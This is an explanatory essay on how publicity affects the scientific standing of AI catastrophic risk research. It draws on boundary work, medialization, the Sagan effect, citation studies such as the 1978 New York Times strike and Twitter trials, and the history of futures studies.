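# Media attention and the scientific legitimacy of AI catastrophic risk research

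## What scientific legitimacy is and how publicity affects it

AI catastrophic risk research is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, up to human extinction, and how to prevent this. Some researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Others test systems for dangerous abilities, or work on law and policy. The field overlaps with AI safety, a wider label whose scope researchers dispute. In the field's short history, its researchers have written bestsellers, signed open letters and joined street protests. Their warnings have made headlines around the world since September 2026, while other scientists still disagree about how much of the work is good science. Researchers who studied nuclear winter, nanotechnology and the long-range future faced a similar problem, which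 raises the question of how publicity affects a field's standing among scientists.

### A short history of the field

Speculation about machines that surpass their makers goes back to the nineteenth century, but organised research on the danger is about 25 years old. According to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018), the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in California in 2000. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to design what he called a friendly AI, with a mind equal or superior to a human's. The institute later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

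University centres followed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and in 2012 the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The subject also attracted publicity early on. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which was hopeful about superhuman machines, became a bestseller in 2005, and the next year he and the investor Peter Thiel helped the Singularity Institute start an annual Singularity Summit. Mainstream computer scientists were less receptive. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel of leading AI researchers, who doubted that an AI would improve itself in a runaway cycle, though some of them recommended more research on the idea.

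AI risk research turned to mainstream machine learning between 2014 and 2016. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. In January 2015, an open letter from the new Future of Life Institute, signed by many AI experts, called research on making AI robust and beneficial important and timely, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund such research. In 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley (Transformer, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*). That same year, Dario Amodei and colleagues published a paper on accidents from badly designed real-world systems, which *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) credits with setting the early technical agenda. The field still grew slowly. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes a nascent community with regular workshops at the large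 AI conferences but no conference of its own.

In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Academic opinion was also changing. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, now calls it a "super, super hot topic". By late 2026 the field has money, applicants and access to politicians, but its acceptance as a science is much less certain.

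### Legitimacy, trust, influence and truth

A field has scientific legitimacy when other scientists accept its questions, methods and practitioners as part of science. Signs of this acceptance include university posts, journals willing to publish the work, grants, citations and the opinions of experts in neighbouring fields. Legitimacy differs from public trust, which is laypeople's readiness to believe the field's practitioners, and from political influence, since officials can act on advice that scientists think worthless. It also doesn't determine whether the field's claims are true.

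Phrenology had popular standing and political influence without scientific legitimacy. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) describes its history in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. The anatomist Franz Joseph Gall had taught that the brain is the organ of the mind, that each mental faculty has its own organ within the brain, and that the size of each organ measures the strength of its faculty. Phrenologists therefore claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull. Their leading Scottish advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a real scientist until at least 1820. He also lobbied successfully for rehabilitation programmes in prisons, arguing that prisoners should train for work that suited their inborn capacities, which a phrenologist would identify by feeling their heads.

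Scientists and their institutions still excluded Combe. He failed to get the chair of logic at Edinburgh University, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely allowed phrenology onto its programme, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a section. The public believed phrenologists, and prison officials acted on their false theory. But Gall was right about some things, and physiologists adopted some of his ideas while still rejecting Combe and other phrenologists.

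This last split matters when measuring legitimacy. A survey of topics in physiology would have shown that Gall's questions were still being studied, even though a survey of professors would have found no phrenologists. Computer science departments could similarly take up catastrophic AI risk as a topic while still distrusting the people who first raised it.

### Boundary work, medialization and the Sagan effect

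Gieryn told the Edinburgh story to explain what he called boundary work. Philosophers had long looked for the one feature that separates science from everything else, without agreeing on it. Gieryn instead studied how editors, funders and scientists draw the line every day. They credit science with characteristics that a rival lacks, so the characteristics they choose depend on the rival. John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, presented science as empirical and useful when he was competing with the Church, but as theoretical and noble for its own sake when he was competing with engineers. Gieryn found that scientists do boundary work when they want to gain authority that another profession holds, keep out rivals who also claim to be scientists, or protect their work from outside control.

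The Edinburgh anatomists, who wanted to exclude phrenologists as rivals, accused them of having a quasi-religious mission, holding theories too vague to be proved wrong, and bypassing specialists to appeal to popular opinion. Combe replied that the specialists had already made up their minds, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. In a modern parallel to the accusation of religion, Saphra compared academics' suspicion of AI safety to what one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

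Boundary work is not always unfair. The anatomists had careers to protect, but their side also had reasonable objections. Combe held that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men. When the philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. A historian who identifies boundary work learns how scientists excluded a field but still has to ask whether they were right to do so.

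Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that many people in AI safety apply the term only to work on catastrophic risks from future systems and treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal. They object that this narrow definition affects who counts as an expert and who takes part in political discussions, and they would prefer one that includes all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. If they are right, the narrow definition may also deprive the field of allies, because scholars of bias and privacy already have the university posts and journal space that a new field needs.

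Gieryn described how scientists use the public for their own ends. The German sociologist Peter Weingart studied the reverse influence. In *Science and the media* (1998), he examined three signs that scientists and the media were drawing closer: the release of results to the press ahead of the journals, the relation between media fame and scientific reputation, and a "Cassandra syndrome", named after the prophetess whose warnings nobody believed. The general process is medialization, in which scientists adapt what they study, what they claim and when they announce it to what the media reward.

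The idea rests on a distinction between two publics. Specialists grant reputation, since only they can judge whether a result is new and sound. The general public, through politicians and donors, grants money and institutional support. Neither fame nor reputation normally brings the other. The danger comes when scientists seek reputation from the general public, for example by overstating a result because editors prefer the bolder version. In *Repercussions of media coverage on science?*, a critical assessment of the medialization thesis, Lehmkuhl, Promies and Leidecker-Sandmann (2023) name oversimplified and exaggerated findings as typical of the changes Weingart had in mind. The likelier effects, such as bigger press offices and a drift towards newsworthy topics, lie between two views in this debate, that scientists' media work is mere show and that science will end up dissolving into the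 media.

The Sagan effect, which concerns individual scientists, is named after Carl Sagan, a Cornell astronomer whose television series *Cosmos* (1980) reached half a billion people. According to *Life cycle of a star* (Marsh, 2019), the term comes from a 1997 report by Jim Hartz and Rick Chappell on the distance between scientists and journalists. *This View of Science* (Shermer, 2002) describes the effect as a belief that a scientist's celebrity is inversely proportional to the quantity and quality of their real research. The neuroscientist Susana Martinez-Conde, quoted in the National Academies' *The Case for the Science Popularizer* (2024), also defines it as a perception about popular scientists. Even if the perception is false, it could do harm if colleagues act on it when they hire, referee or vote.

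Shermer reports that Sagan's biographers blame his popular fame for Harvard's decision to deny him tenure and the National Academy of Sciences' decision not to admit him. Harvard is the weaker example, because it decided in the late 1960s, more than ten years before *Cosmos*. The biologist Jared Diamond, a member of the Academy, describes its decision in *Kinship With The Stars*. Sagan was among the top 60 candidates in a postal ballot, all of whom the Academy usually admits without discussion. At the annual meeting, however, someone challenged him. He then needed the votes of two-thirds of those present, and more than a third voted against him. Diamond could recall only one other such rejection in two decades, during which the Academy elected more than a thousand scientists.

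Sagan's opponents talked mostly about procedure and his thin research record. Diamond suspects that Sagan's success as a populariser, and the jealousy it caused, counted for more, but he had missed the meeting and had to infer the motives. Fame may well have won Sagan postal votes from members in distant fields who had never read his papers, so publicity may have helped him in the ballot before it hurt him at the meeting.

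### Four ways publicity could change a field's standing

At best, publicity attracts people who later help a field gain legitimacy. A bestseller or newspaper story reaches students, donors, and scientists in other departments who would not otherwise read a specialist paper. Some of them take the coverage as a sign that the work matters and read it. A few join the field, bringing grants and citations, and ten years later they sit on hiring committees. The early steps have clearly happened in AI. The publication Transformer, whose main funder also pays for a good deal of AI safety research, reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. Applications to MATS, a training programme for newcomers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

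If publicity works this way, citations should rise after a burst of coverage, and rise more for publicised work than for comparable work that reporters ignored. Many of the new citations should come from outside the field. An influx of new researchers is little evidence of legitimacy on its own, because a field can gain people without gaining acceptance. According to Transformer, some language researchers complain that newcomers to one popular branch of AI safety do not engage with mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods.

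Publicity could also provoke resentment. Scientists learn to qualify every claim, credit every colleague and keep themselves out of the prose, and they may resent someone who becomes famous by breaking these rules on television. Some are jealous, and others assume that a person with time for interviews has finished with research. They act on these feelings wherever they have a vote. If resentment is the cause, the penalty would fall on the person and not on the claim. Referees who can see a famous name would be harsher than referees who cannot, and colleagues would use the ideas while excluding the person who proposed them, as the physiologists did with phrenology. The penalty would also vary with manner and discipline. Diamond's impression was that popularisers fare better in evolutionary biology and medicine than in chemistry, mathematics or astronomy, and that those who project their own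 personality get more abuse. He adds that young scientists stay quiet until they have tenure, which makes the penalty hard to detect because most of those who do speak up are people their colleagues can no longer hurt much.

A third possibility is that the field may be misjudged without anyone's ill will. Reporters choose what is striking, and a forecast of extinction within ten years is more striking than a new method for testing a model. Other scientists then learn about the field from the forecast and judge everyone in it by that forecast, including researchers who never agreed with it. Sociologists of medialization see this pattern in the history of climate research. They argue that some climate scientists made alarming predictions from the 1970s onwards to win attention, and that when attention declined, reporters attacked the scientists' credibility and treated a simple error in an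 authoritative report as evidence of forgery.

If this mechanism operates, the reputation of cautious researchers would rise and fall with the statements of famous ones, and critics would quote interviews more than papers. Standing would drop when a dated prediction fails and recover if a bold one comes true. Cautious researchers would also start to rename their work or disown their louder colleagues. Krueger describes a similar guilt by association, in which unsubstantiated claims on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers publish, lead some established academics to think its users combine high confidence with little knowledge. However, those academics were reacting to a forum rather than to newspapers.

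Finally, publicity may have no effect on legitimacy. Suppose that a field studies an event that has never happened, and so has little of the evidence that referees want. Journals reject its papers, and its researchers, who think the danger is urgent, take it to the public. An onlooker who sees both the television interviews and the rejections blames the publicity for the rejections, when weak evidence caused both. In 1989, for example, the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced through the press that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result, and a quieter announcement would probably only have delayed their loss of credibility. If publicity has no effect, rejection should come before the turn to the press as often as after it, fields with equally good evidence should have equal standing however famous they are,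 and standing should rise when the evidence improves, with or without press coverage.

For AI, the order of events cannot show which of these accounts is right, because AI systems became far more capable during the same years in which the field became famous. Computer scientists who took up the subject after 2023 may have been responding to the warnings or to the systems' new abilities. Some researchers may also feel too rushed to publish. Jacob Hilton, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Such a person may be outspoken in public and absent from the journals without ever having had a paper rejected. Anyone who counted journal articles would then conclude that journals had rejected the field, when many of its members had never submitted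 a paper.

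## Measuring whether publicity helped or harmed a field

To tell these accounts apart, researchers must estimate how a field would have fared without the publicity. Nobody can observe that, so they compare publicized cases with similar ones that got no publicity. They have done this fairly well for scientific papers and less well for individual scientists. For whole fields, historians have only a few imperfect cases to compare.

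### Choosing indicators, a date and a comparison

Universities, journals, funders and neighbouring experts can all accept or reject a field, but at different speeds. A professor may hold a post for thirty years, so university departments are slow to reflect a change of opinion. Grants come sooner, but a large one may reflect only a single donor's enthusiasm. Most research on publicity uses citations because they are easy to count, but citations measure attention, which can exist without approval. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that articles with frequent news coverage gained more citations per year after their retraction, possibly because the coverage had made them more visible. A historian who sees a field's citations rise should therefore read some of the citing papers, or find a survey of experts,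 before concluding that other scientists have accepted the field.

The count needs a starting date before the publicity began, and figures for some years before that date, because a field that was already growing would probably have kept growing. That date is hard to fix for AI risk. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and the open letter and Musk's donation followed together in 2015. Starting in 2015 would include the book's effect in the baseline and might attribute the donation's effect to the letter. Starting in 2013 avoids the first mistake, but no starting date can separate the letter's effect from the donation's.

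A comparison field helps estimate how much a field would have grown without publicity. Suppose a field's papers in leading journals rise from 10 to 40 a year in the decade after a bestseller, while those of a similar field without a bestseller rise from 10 to 25. The comparison suggests that 15 of the 30 extra papers would have appeared anyway and that publicity accounts for the other 15. This only works if the two fields had equal prospects at the start, which is unlikely because reporters don't choose subjects at random. If what attracts reporters to a field also attracts scientists, the publicised field would have grown faster even without the coverage.

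### Reporters pick papers that would do well anyway

*A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that the most highly cited tenth of papers appear in the mainstream media 3.8 times as often as their share of the literature would predict. The pattern holds even for coverage in the year of publication, when papers have had little time to collect citations. Reporters may be good at spotting important work, or their coverage may bring the citations, and the figure is consistent with both explanations.

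In physics, how well publicity predicts citations seems to depend a great deal on the outlet. *Does publicity in the science press drive citations?* (2021), by Manolis Antonoyiannakis, compares eight outlets that highlight articles from the journal *Physical Review Letters*. The best predictor of citations up to seven years later was a Viewpoint, a commentary in the American Physical Society's magazine *Physics*. Outlets that vet papers more strictly were generally better predictors, which Antonoyiannakis calls a vindication of peer review. However, his sample left out the mainstream press, as Physics Today's *Promoted physics studies are cited more* points out.

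Studies of the mainstream press usually find a correlation between coverage and citations. Times Higher Education's *Research covered in mainstream media ‘gets more citations’* describes an analysis that tried to adjust for the reputations of authors and journals and still found a strong link, though the researchers said they could not confidently assert a cause. Adjusting for reputation doesn't solve the problem, since a reporter can recognise a striking result by an unknown author.

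### The New York Times strike of 1978

David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, and his collaborators compared 1979 *New England Journal of Medicine* articles that the *New York Times* had covered with uncovered articles of the same category in the same issue (UCSD, 1991). They chose this journal because the newspaper gave it far more attention than any other scientific journal. The covered articles received significantly more citations in each of the next ten years, including 73% more in the first. A newspaper strike made it possible to separate the effect of coverage from the newspaper's choice of which articles to cover.

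Phillips wanted to know whether coverage in the *Times* had caused the citation advantage in 1979 or whether the newspaper had merely "earmarked" articles that other scientists would have cited anyway. A strike kept the newspaper off sale from August to November 1978, but it still printed a reduced edition of record. Its journalists continued to choose medical articles to report, but the public never saw the reports. These articles had no citation advantage over the others, so Phillips concluded that coverage had caused the difference in 1979.

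If an uncovered article receives 10 citations in its first year, a covered article receives 17.3. The extra citations could come from the publicity, from journalists choosing articles that would have been cited more anyway, or from both. During the strike, journalists still chose articles but their coverage did not reach readers, so those articles show how the journalists' choices do without publicity. If they also receive 10 citations, publicity accounts for all 7.3 extra citations.

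The strike lasted only three months, however, so the second comparison included few articles and its result is imprecise. If the articles the newspaper chose would have received 12 citations without publicity, the newspaper's choice explains 2 of the extra citations and coverage explains 5.3. Coverage would then have raised citations by 44%, from 12 to 17.3, rather than by 73%. If they would have received 14, the effect falls to 24%. It disappears only if they would have received all 17.3 without publicity, in which case the strike comparison should have shown a large advantage for the chosen articles. Phillips's result is therefore good evidence that coverage had some effect, but weaker evidence that the effect was as large as 73%.

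The estimate could also be too high or too low. Journalists writing for an edition that nobody would buy may have chosen articles less carefully than usual. The articles from the strike months would then have been more ordinary than the usual favourites, and the calculation would exaggerate the effect of coverage. If other newspapers or broadcasters reported some of the same articles during the strike, the calculation would understate the effect, because those articles still got publicity.

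Phillips thought the *Times* worked as a filter for doctors with too much to read. Some saw a finding in the newspaper before they opened the journal, and others would never have opened the journal. Search engines and alerts now do some of that filtering for researchers, so a newspaper may matter less to them than it did in 1979.

### Randomised trials of promotion on Twitter

Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing at random which papers to publicize, so that the publicized papers should be no better on average than the rest. Several teams have promoted a random half or fifth of a set of published papers on Twitter (now X) and counted citations later.

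*Social media improves cardiothoracic surgery literature dissemination*, by the surgeon Jessica Luc and colleagues, describes a trial of 112 articles. A network of surgeons tweeted half of them over 14 days to a combined following of about 53,000. After a year, the tweeted articles had gained 3.1 citations on average and the others 0.7. In *Intention to Tweet* (2020), the publishing consultant Phil Davis doubted the result, partly because the paper did not state where its citation counts came from. He then rebuilt the data from a list of the articles. In his reanalysis, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Tweeting study yields no benefit* (2020), the tweeted articles had 5.5 citations after about 2.4 years and the others 4.9, a gap that chance could easily produce. The list also contained 16 editorials, although Luc and colleagues had said that they excluded editorials.

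Luc and two co-authors stood by their results. They argued that citations counted at 2.4 years could not test a claim about citations at one year, and they declined to share their data, calling it their intellectual property. Davis (2020), in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally*, replied that citations accumulate. An early lead could still shrink if the other articles caught up, but he found no lead in any of the four years he checked. The large effect in this trial deserves little weight unless Luc and the co-authors release the data.

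A cardiology trial of 694 articles had a different weakness, a statistical model that made its estimate look far more precise than it was. The trial reported 12% more citations for tweeted articles, with a margin of error from 8% to 15%, down from 43% in a preliminary report. It used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, but citation counts vary much more than that because a few papers collect a great many. *Desperately Seeking (Statistical) Significance* (Davis, 2022) applied a model that allows for the extra variation and found a gain of 13%, with a margin from a 5% loss to a 33% gain. *Fill in the blank leads to more citations* (Davis, 2022), in The Scholarly Kitchen, had already calculated that a trial would need about 6,700 papers to detect a difference of one citation reliably. Readers also had free access to the tweeted articles for 24 hours,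 which may have raised citations by itself.

Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a well-known scientist tweeting about a paper in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. Eleven life scientists, with an average of about 15,000 followers, took one journal each. Each month a random draw picked five new articles from each journal, and the scientist tweeted about one and kept the other four as controls, for a total of 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls. On the day of the tweet, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls. Three years later, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant.

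The longest follow-up is in neurosurgery. In *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?*, Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues (2025) compared citations to 177 articles after four and a half years. The journal's account had promoted half of them with a single tweet. The tweeted articles had fewer citations than the others, though again the difference was not significant. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports a median of one citation in both groups after about a year in #TweetTheJournal, a trial of 162 articles.

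| Where the papers appeared | Papers | Promotion | Citations of promoted papers, compared with the rest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International Journal of Public Health* | 130 | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 13% more, not significant | Branch and colleagues |
| Cardiology journals | 694 | Tweet and a day's free access | 13% more, not significant on reanalysis | Davis |
| Two thoracic surgery journals | 112 | Tweet, retweeted by a network | 12% more, not significant on reanalysis | The Scholarly Kitchen |
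| *Cephalalgia*, a headache journal | 48 | Press releases, graphics, news outlets and social media | 11% to 19% more, significant in two databases of three | Branch and colleagues |
| Eleven life-science journals | 550 | One tweet by a popular scientist | 7% to 12% more, not significant | Branch and colleagues |
| *Acta Neurochirurgica* | 177 | One tweet by the journal | 23% fewer, not significant | Schmidt and colleagues |

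Most of these trials found no significant effect, but five of the six estimates in the table lie between 7% and 19%. If promotion had no effect, more of the estimates should have been negative. A gain of around a tenth would fit most of the results, but the trials were too small to confirm it. Branch and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers to detect a 12% gain and 770 to detect a 7% gain. The neurosurgery trial's estimate was negative, with a margin of error from a 43% loss to a 5% gain, so the true effect of a single tweet could still be zero.

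Any gain is much smaller than the 73% in the strike study. One reason may be that few people clicked through to the papers. The average tweet in the life-science trial had 2,973 views but led to only 18 clicks on the paper. Another is that the trials measured what publicity does for a paper picked at random, while the strike study measured what it did for papers that journalists had found interesting. Coverage may help a striking finding more than a dull one. Reporters rarely give a dull field much coverage, so the strike study is in this respect a closer guide to AI risk research.

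### Do popular scientists pay a penalty?

The Sagan effect combines the claim that popular scientists do less or worse research with the claim that colleagues penalise them for being popular. These claims need separate tests. Sagan's rejection by the National Academy of Sciences cannot settle either one, because we cannot know whether the Academy would have elected him if he had done the same research but never made *Cosmos*.

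In 2008 the physicist Pablo Jensen and colleagues studied several thousand researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation. They found that scientists who were active in outreach were also active in research, and that outreach had almost no effect on their careers in either direction. The same year, Hans Peter Peters and colleagues published a survey of 1,354 epidemiologists and stem-cell researchers in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Far more of them thought contact with journalists had helped their careers than thought it had done harm. Martinez-Conde, reviewing the research in 2016, found little support for the idea that popular scientists are poor researchers, though she thought the prejudice persisted.

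These studies have the same selection problem as the studies of newspaper coverage. Reporters call successful scientists, and universities put them forward for interviews, so researchers may appear in public because they are productive. If strong researchers do most of the outreach, their talent could hide a penalty for it. The French researchers also already had permanent jobs, so the sample would not include anyone a hiring committee had turned down for appearing on television too often. For a young AI researcher without a post, the findings are therefore less reassuring than they look.

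### Why famous failures mislead

Comparing fields is also difficult because historians mostly know about fields that became either famous or respectable. The table below describes 100 invented fields that differ in how good their initial evidence was and in whether reporters covered them.

| Evidence at the start | Publicity | Fields | Accepted by other scientists | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
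| Strong | Famous | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Strong | Obscure | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Weak | Famous | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Weak | Obscure | 70 | 7 | 63 |

In this table publicity has no effect. Scientists accept 70% of the fields with strong evidence and 10% of those with weak evidence, whether or not the fields are famous. Yet they accept 8 of the 20 famous fields (40%) and 14 of the 80 obscure ones (17.5%), because reporters favoured fields with strong evidence. To someone who knew all 100 fields but not the state of their evidence, publicity would seem to have more than doubled a field's chances.

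A historian working from memory would reach the opposite conclusion, that fame makes a field more likely to fail. The 66 obscure failures left no bestsellers and few records, so the historian would compare the 20 famous fields, 12 of which failed, with only the 14 obscure ones that grew into ordinary disciplines. Nuclear winter, nanotechnology and cryonics are natural cases for comparison with AI risk because they were famous, so a list of such cases cannot show how often similar fields failed without attracting attention.

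A historian would get a better sample by starting from a source that did not depend on fame, such as an old list of grant applications or conference sessions, and following every field on it. The historian would also have to judge each field's evidence as it stood before the publicity. Publicity may bring in money for better evidence, and comparing fields whose evidence ended up equally good would hide that benefit.

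### What studies of papers cannot show about a field

Studies that compare papers within a journal miss any effect that all the papers share. In the life-science trial, each tweeted paper had four controls from the same journal and month. If the tweets had made scientists think less of the whole journal, all five papers would have been harmed equally and the comparison would have shown no difference. The guilt by association that Krueger describes is a shared effect of this kind. Similarly, if a newspaper story led doctors to read a whole issue of a journal, the articles it didn't mention would gain citations too, and a comparison within that issue would underestimate the effect of coverage.

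Publicity that gains citations for one paper could also take them from others in its field. Authors usually cite only a few works on any one point, so a doctor who had read about one heart study in the *Times* might have cited it in place of another. The covered article would then gain citations while cardiology as a whole gained none.

The papers in these studies had already passed peer review, and most were in medicine and biology, whose status as sciences was not in doubt. AI risk researchers have often publicised forecasts and arguments that no journal had reviewed, in a field whose standing was already in question. The Twitter trials suggest that promoting a published paper on testing AI models would at worst waste a researcher's time, but they offer no such guidance on giving a television interview about extinction.

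To judge whether publicity helped or harmed a field, a historian has to study individual cases through referees' reports, hiring decisions and the minutes of scientific societies from before and after the publicity. Such records give people's stated reasons for rejecting a field, and sometimes show that they had rejected it before the press covered it. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, as Diamond suspected in Sagan's case.

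## Separating scholarship from popular forecasting in futures studies

Futures studies, the study of possible, probable and preferable futures, became famous around 1970, a few years after the first university course on the subject. Its scholars have since tried to show that their work differs from bestselling forecasts. They changed the field's name, gave up prediction, formed professional bodies and worked as consultants. Enough time has passed to assess the results of each attempt.

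### From RAND to *Future Shock*

The novelist H. G. Wells called for a systematic study of the future in a lecture at the Royal Institution in 1902, but the work began in earnest only after the Second World War. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that grew out of a US Air Force project, had to plan for weapons that would take decades to develop. The physicist Herman Kahn wrote scenarios for it, plausible stories about how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, to expose what military planners were assuming. The mathematician Olaf Helmer and his colleagues devised the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Kahn became a public figure with *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), and people often name him as a model for Dr. Strangelove. He and other RAND staff later left to found institutes of their own, as Rejeski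 and Olson recount in *Has Futurism Failed?*

European intellectuals had other aims. The French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel started the Futuribles group in 1961 to discuss which futures were possible and desirable. The journalist Robert Jungk held workshops in which the people affected by a plan imagined alternatives to it. Seefried's *Shaping Tomorrow's World* distinguishes three styles of thought in these years: a technical one aimed at forecasting and planning, a normative one concerned with values, and a critical one aimed at emancipating people. Followers of the three styles competed bitterly for money and prestige.

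The journalist Alvin Toffler introduced the term "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article for the disorientation that rapid change causes, by analogy with culture shock. The next year he taught "Social Change and the Future" at the New School for Social Research in New York, which Kristóf and Nováky (2023), in *The Story of Futures Studies*, count as the first university course in the field. He talked to hundreds of experts and worked as a consultant for IBM and Xerox, according to an EBSCO biography. *Future Shock* (1970) made him famous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Alvin Toffler, author of 1970 bestseller ‘Future Shock,’ dies at 87* (2016), the Washington Post called him the "Buck Rogers of predictive sociology", and some critics thought his books were glossy over-simplifications.

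More bestsellers followed, including *The Limits to Growth* (1972) and Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980). American universities opened dozens of courses on the future and several degree programmes. By 1975 the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, had five analysts in a Futures Research Group. President Carter commissioned a gloomy report on the year 2000, which sold 1.5 million copies. In 1980 a general assembly of the World Future Society drew record attendance, and Rejeski and Olson suggest that the American movement peaked that year. They credit the growth partly to the books and partly to a common confidence around 1970 that social scientists could solve large problems. Nobody can separate the two influences, because they coincided.

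### Was it an accepted discipline?

According to Kristóf and Nováky, futures studies was a generally accepted academic discipline by the 1960s. Their evidence is that futurists of that era founded most of the leading federations and journals and the first doctoral and master's programmes. The table lists the main openings, with dates from their article, and two closures that Rejeski and Olson report.

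| Year | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | World Future Society; Toffler's course | |
| 1968 | *Futures* (journal) | |
| 1969 | *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* (journal); first doctoral programme, University of Massachusetts | |
| 1973 | World Futures Studies Federation | |
| 1975 | First master's programme, University of Houston–Clear Lake | |
| Early 1980s | | Futures Research Group, Congressional Research Service |
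| 1995 | | Office of Technology Assessment, US Congress |
| 1996 | *Journal of Futures Studies* | |
| 1999 | *Foresight* (journal) | |
| 2002 | Association of Professional Futurists | |
| 2010 | First European master's programme, Free University of Berlin | |
| 2012 | Master's programme, University of Turku | |
| 2013 | *European Journal of Futures Research* | |

Judging by these dates, the 1960s are too early for the separation. The field had one doctoral programme before 1970 and no master's programme until 1975, and Europe's first master's programme came 35 years after that. Most of the list consists of journals and federations that futurists founded themselves, which shows that the field had members but not that sociologists or economists respected it. The two oldest journals are included in the main citation indexes, which is better evidence of acceptance because futurists do not control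 the indexes.

Jim Dator, who founded the Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies, began teaching at Virginia Tech in 1966 or 1967. In *The WFSF and I* (2005), he recalls searching the library for anything that seemed to deal with the future, because he had to build a curriculum from nothing. In *Futures studies as applied knowledge*, Dator (1996) reports that the main directory of American graduate programmes had no entry for futures studies in its 19-page index, although a few American universities offered degrees in it. Introducing 25 essays on the field in 1998, he asked why people had never heard of it after more than 30 years of serious academic and consulting work. The political scientist Debora Halbert, who studied with him, writes in *Serendipitous Connections and the Future of Futures Studies* (Halbert, 2013) that she had not heard of the field until she arrived in Hawaii for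 graduate school.

The futurist Richard Slaughter found the prose of the 1975 volume *The Future as an Academic Discipline* turgid and its analysis dull. He later wrote that futures studies was not an academic discipline at that time, but by the late 1990s he thought it was. In *Colonising the future*, Ziauddin Sardar (1993) called the field a discipline in the making, with its own methods, journals and classics, and expected it to gain full recognition soon. In *The resistance to scientific theory in futures and foresight*, Fergnani and Chermack (2021) set out to explain why the field had still failed to join the social scientific establishment.

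These witnesses are all insiders, and some had reasons to exaggerate how much they were neglected, just as historians of the field have reasons to exaggerate its success. But the gaps in the directory do not depend on anyone's memory. Futures studies was an organised profession by the mid-1970s, and most other scholars seem to have ignored it.

### Changing the name

The political scientist Ossip Flechtheim coined "futurology" in the 1940s for a new science of the future. Seefried writes that in the United States its main users were journalists, who usually meant forecasting, while in West Germany it suggested left-wing ideas about reshaping society. During the 1970s futurists settled on "futures studies". The plural signalled that more than one future was possible, and the term also made room for laypeople's knowledge. Many later preferred "foresight", and the Houston master's programme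 took that name in 2007.

Each new name described the work better than the old one. "Foresight" also suited governments and companies, which could commission a foresight exercise without appearing to seek prophecy. The change seems to have achieved little among scholars. Fourteen years after Houston's change, Fergnani and Chermack, writing about "futures and foresight", found the field still outside the establishment. The new names also did not separate the field from popular forecasters. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies* distinguishes "responsible practitioners" from "pop futurists" who make confident predictions, and refers readers to its entry on pseudoscience for more on the latter.

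Renaming the field also scattered its literature under several names. When the sociologist Christian Dayé searched a large database for articles in the field, he had to use three terms, "futures research", "futures studies" and "futurology". He left out "foresight", so his sample probably missed many of the consultants' papers. A newcomer who knows only one of the names will also miss papers.

### Giving up prediction

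Early futurists hoped to make accurate forecasts and were embarrassed when they failed. Rejeski and Olson mention the "leisure society" that automation was supposed to bring, and rival forecasts of endless growth and ecological collapse that could not both come true. Many futurists then said that they did not make predictions. Dator advises running from anyone who claims to know the future. He thinks the future emerges from events, trends, people's images of the future and the actions they take because of those images, so a futurist should help people compare several futures and choose among them. Andersson (2012) quotes a passage in which even Toffler, the most famous popular forecaster, set futurists apart from astrologers and palm readers, whose business was prediction.

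Scenarios were useful to some clients. Planners at Royal Dutch Shell brought Kahn's method to the company in the late 1960s, and Rejeski and Olson say that the planners' work led Shell to diversify its oil supplies before the 1973 embargo. This is a single success described in hindsight, and a fair test would also include companies that wrote scenarios and gained nothing, and companies that diversified without them.

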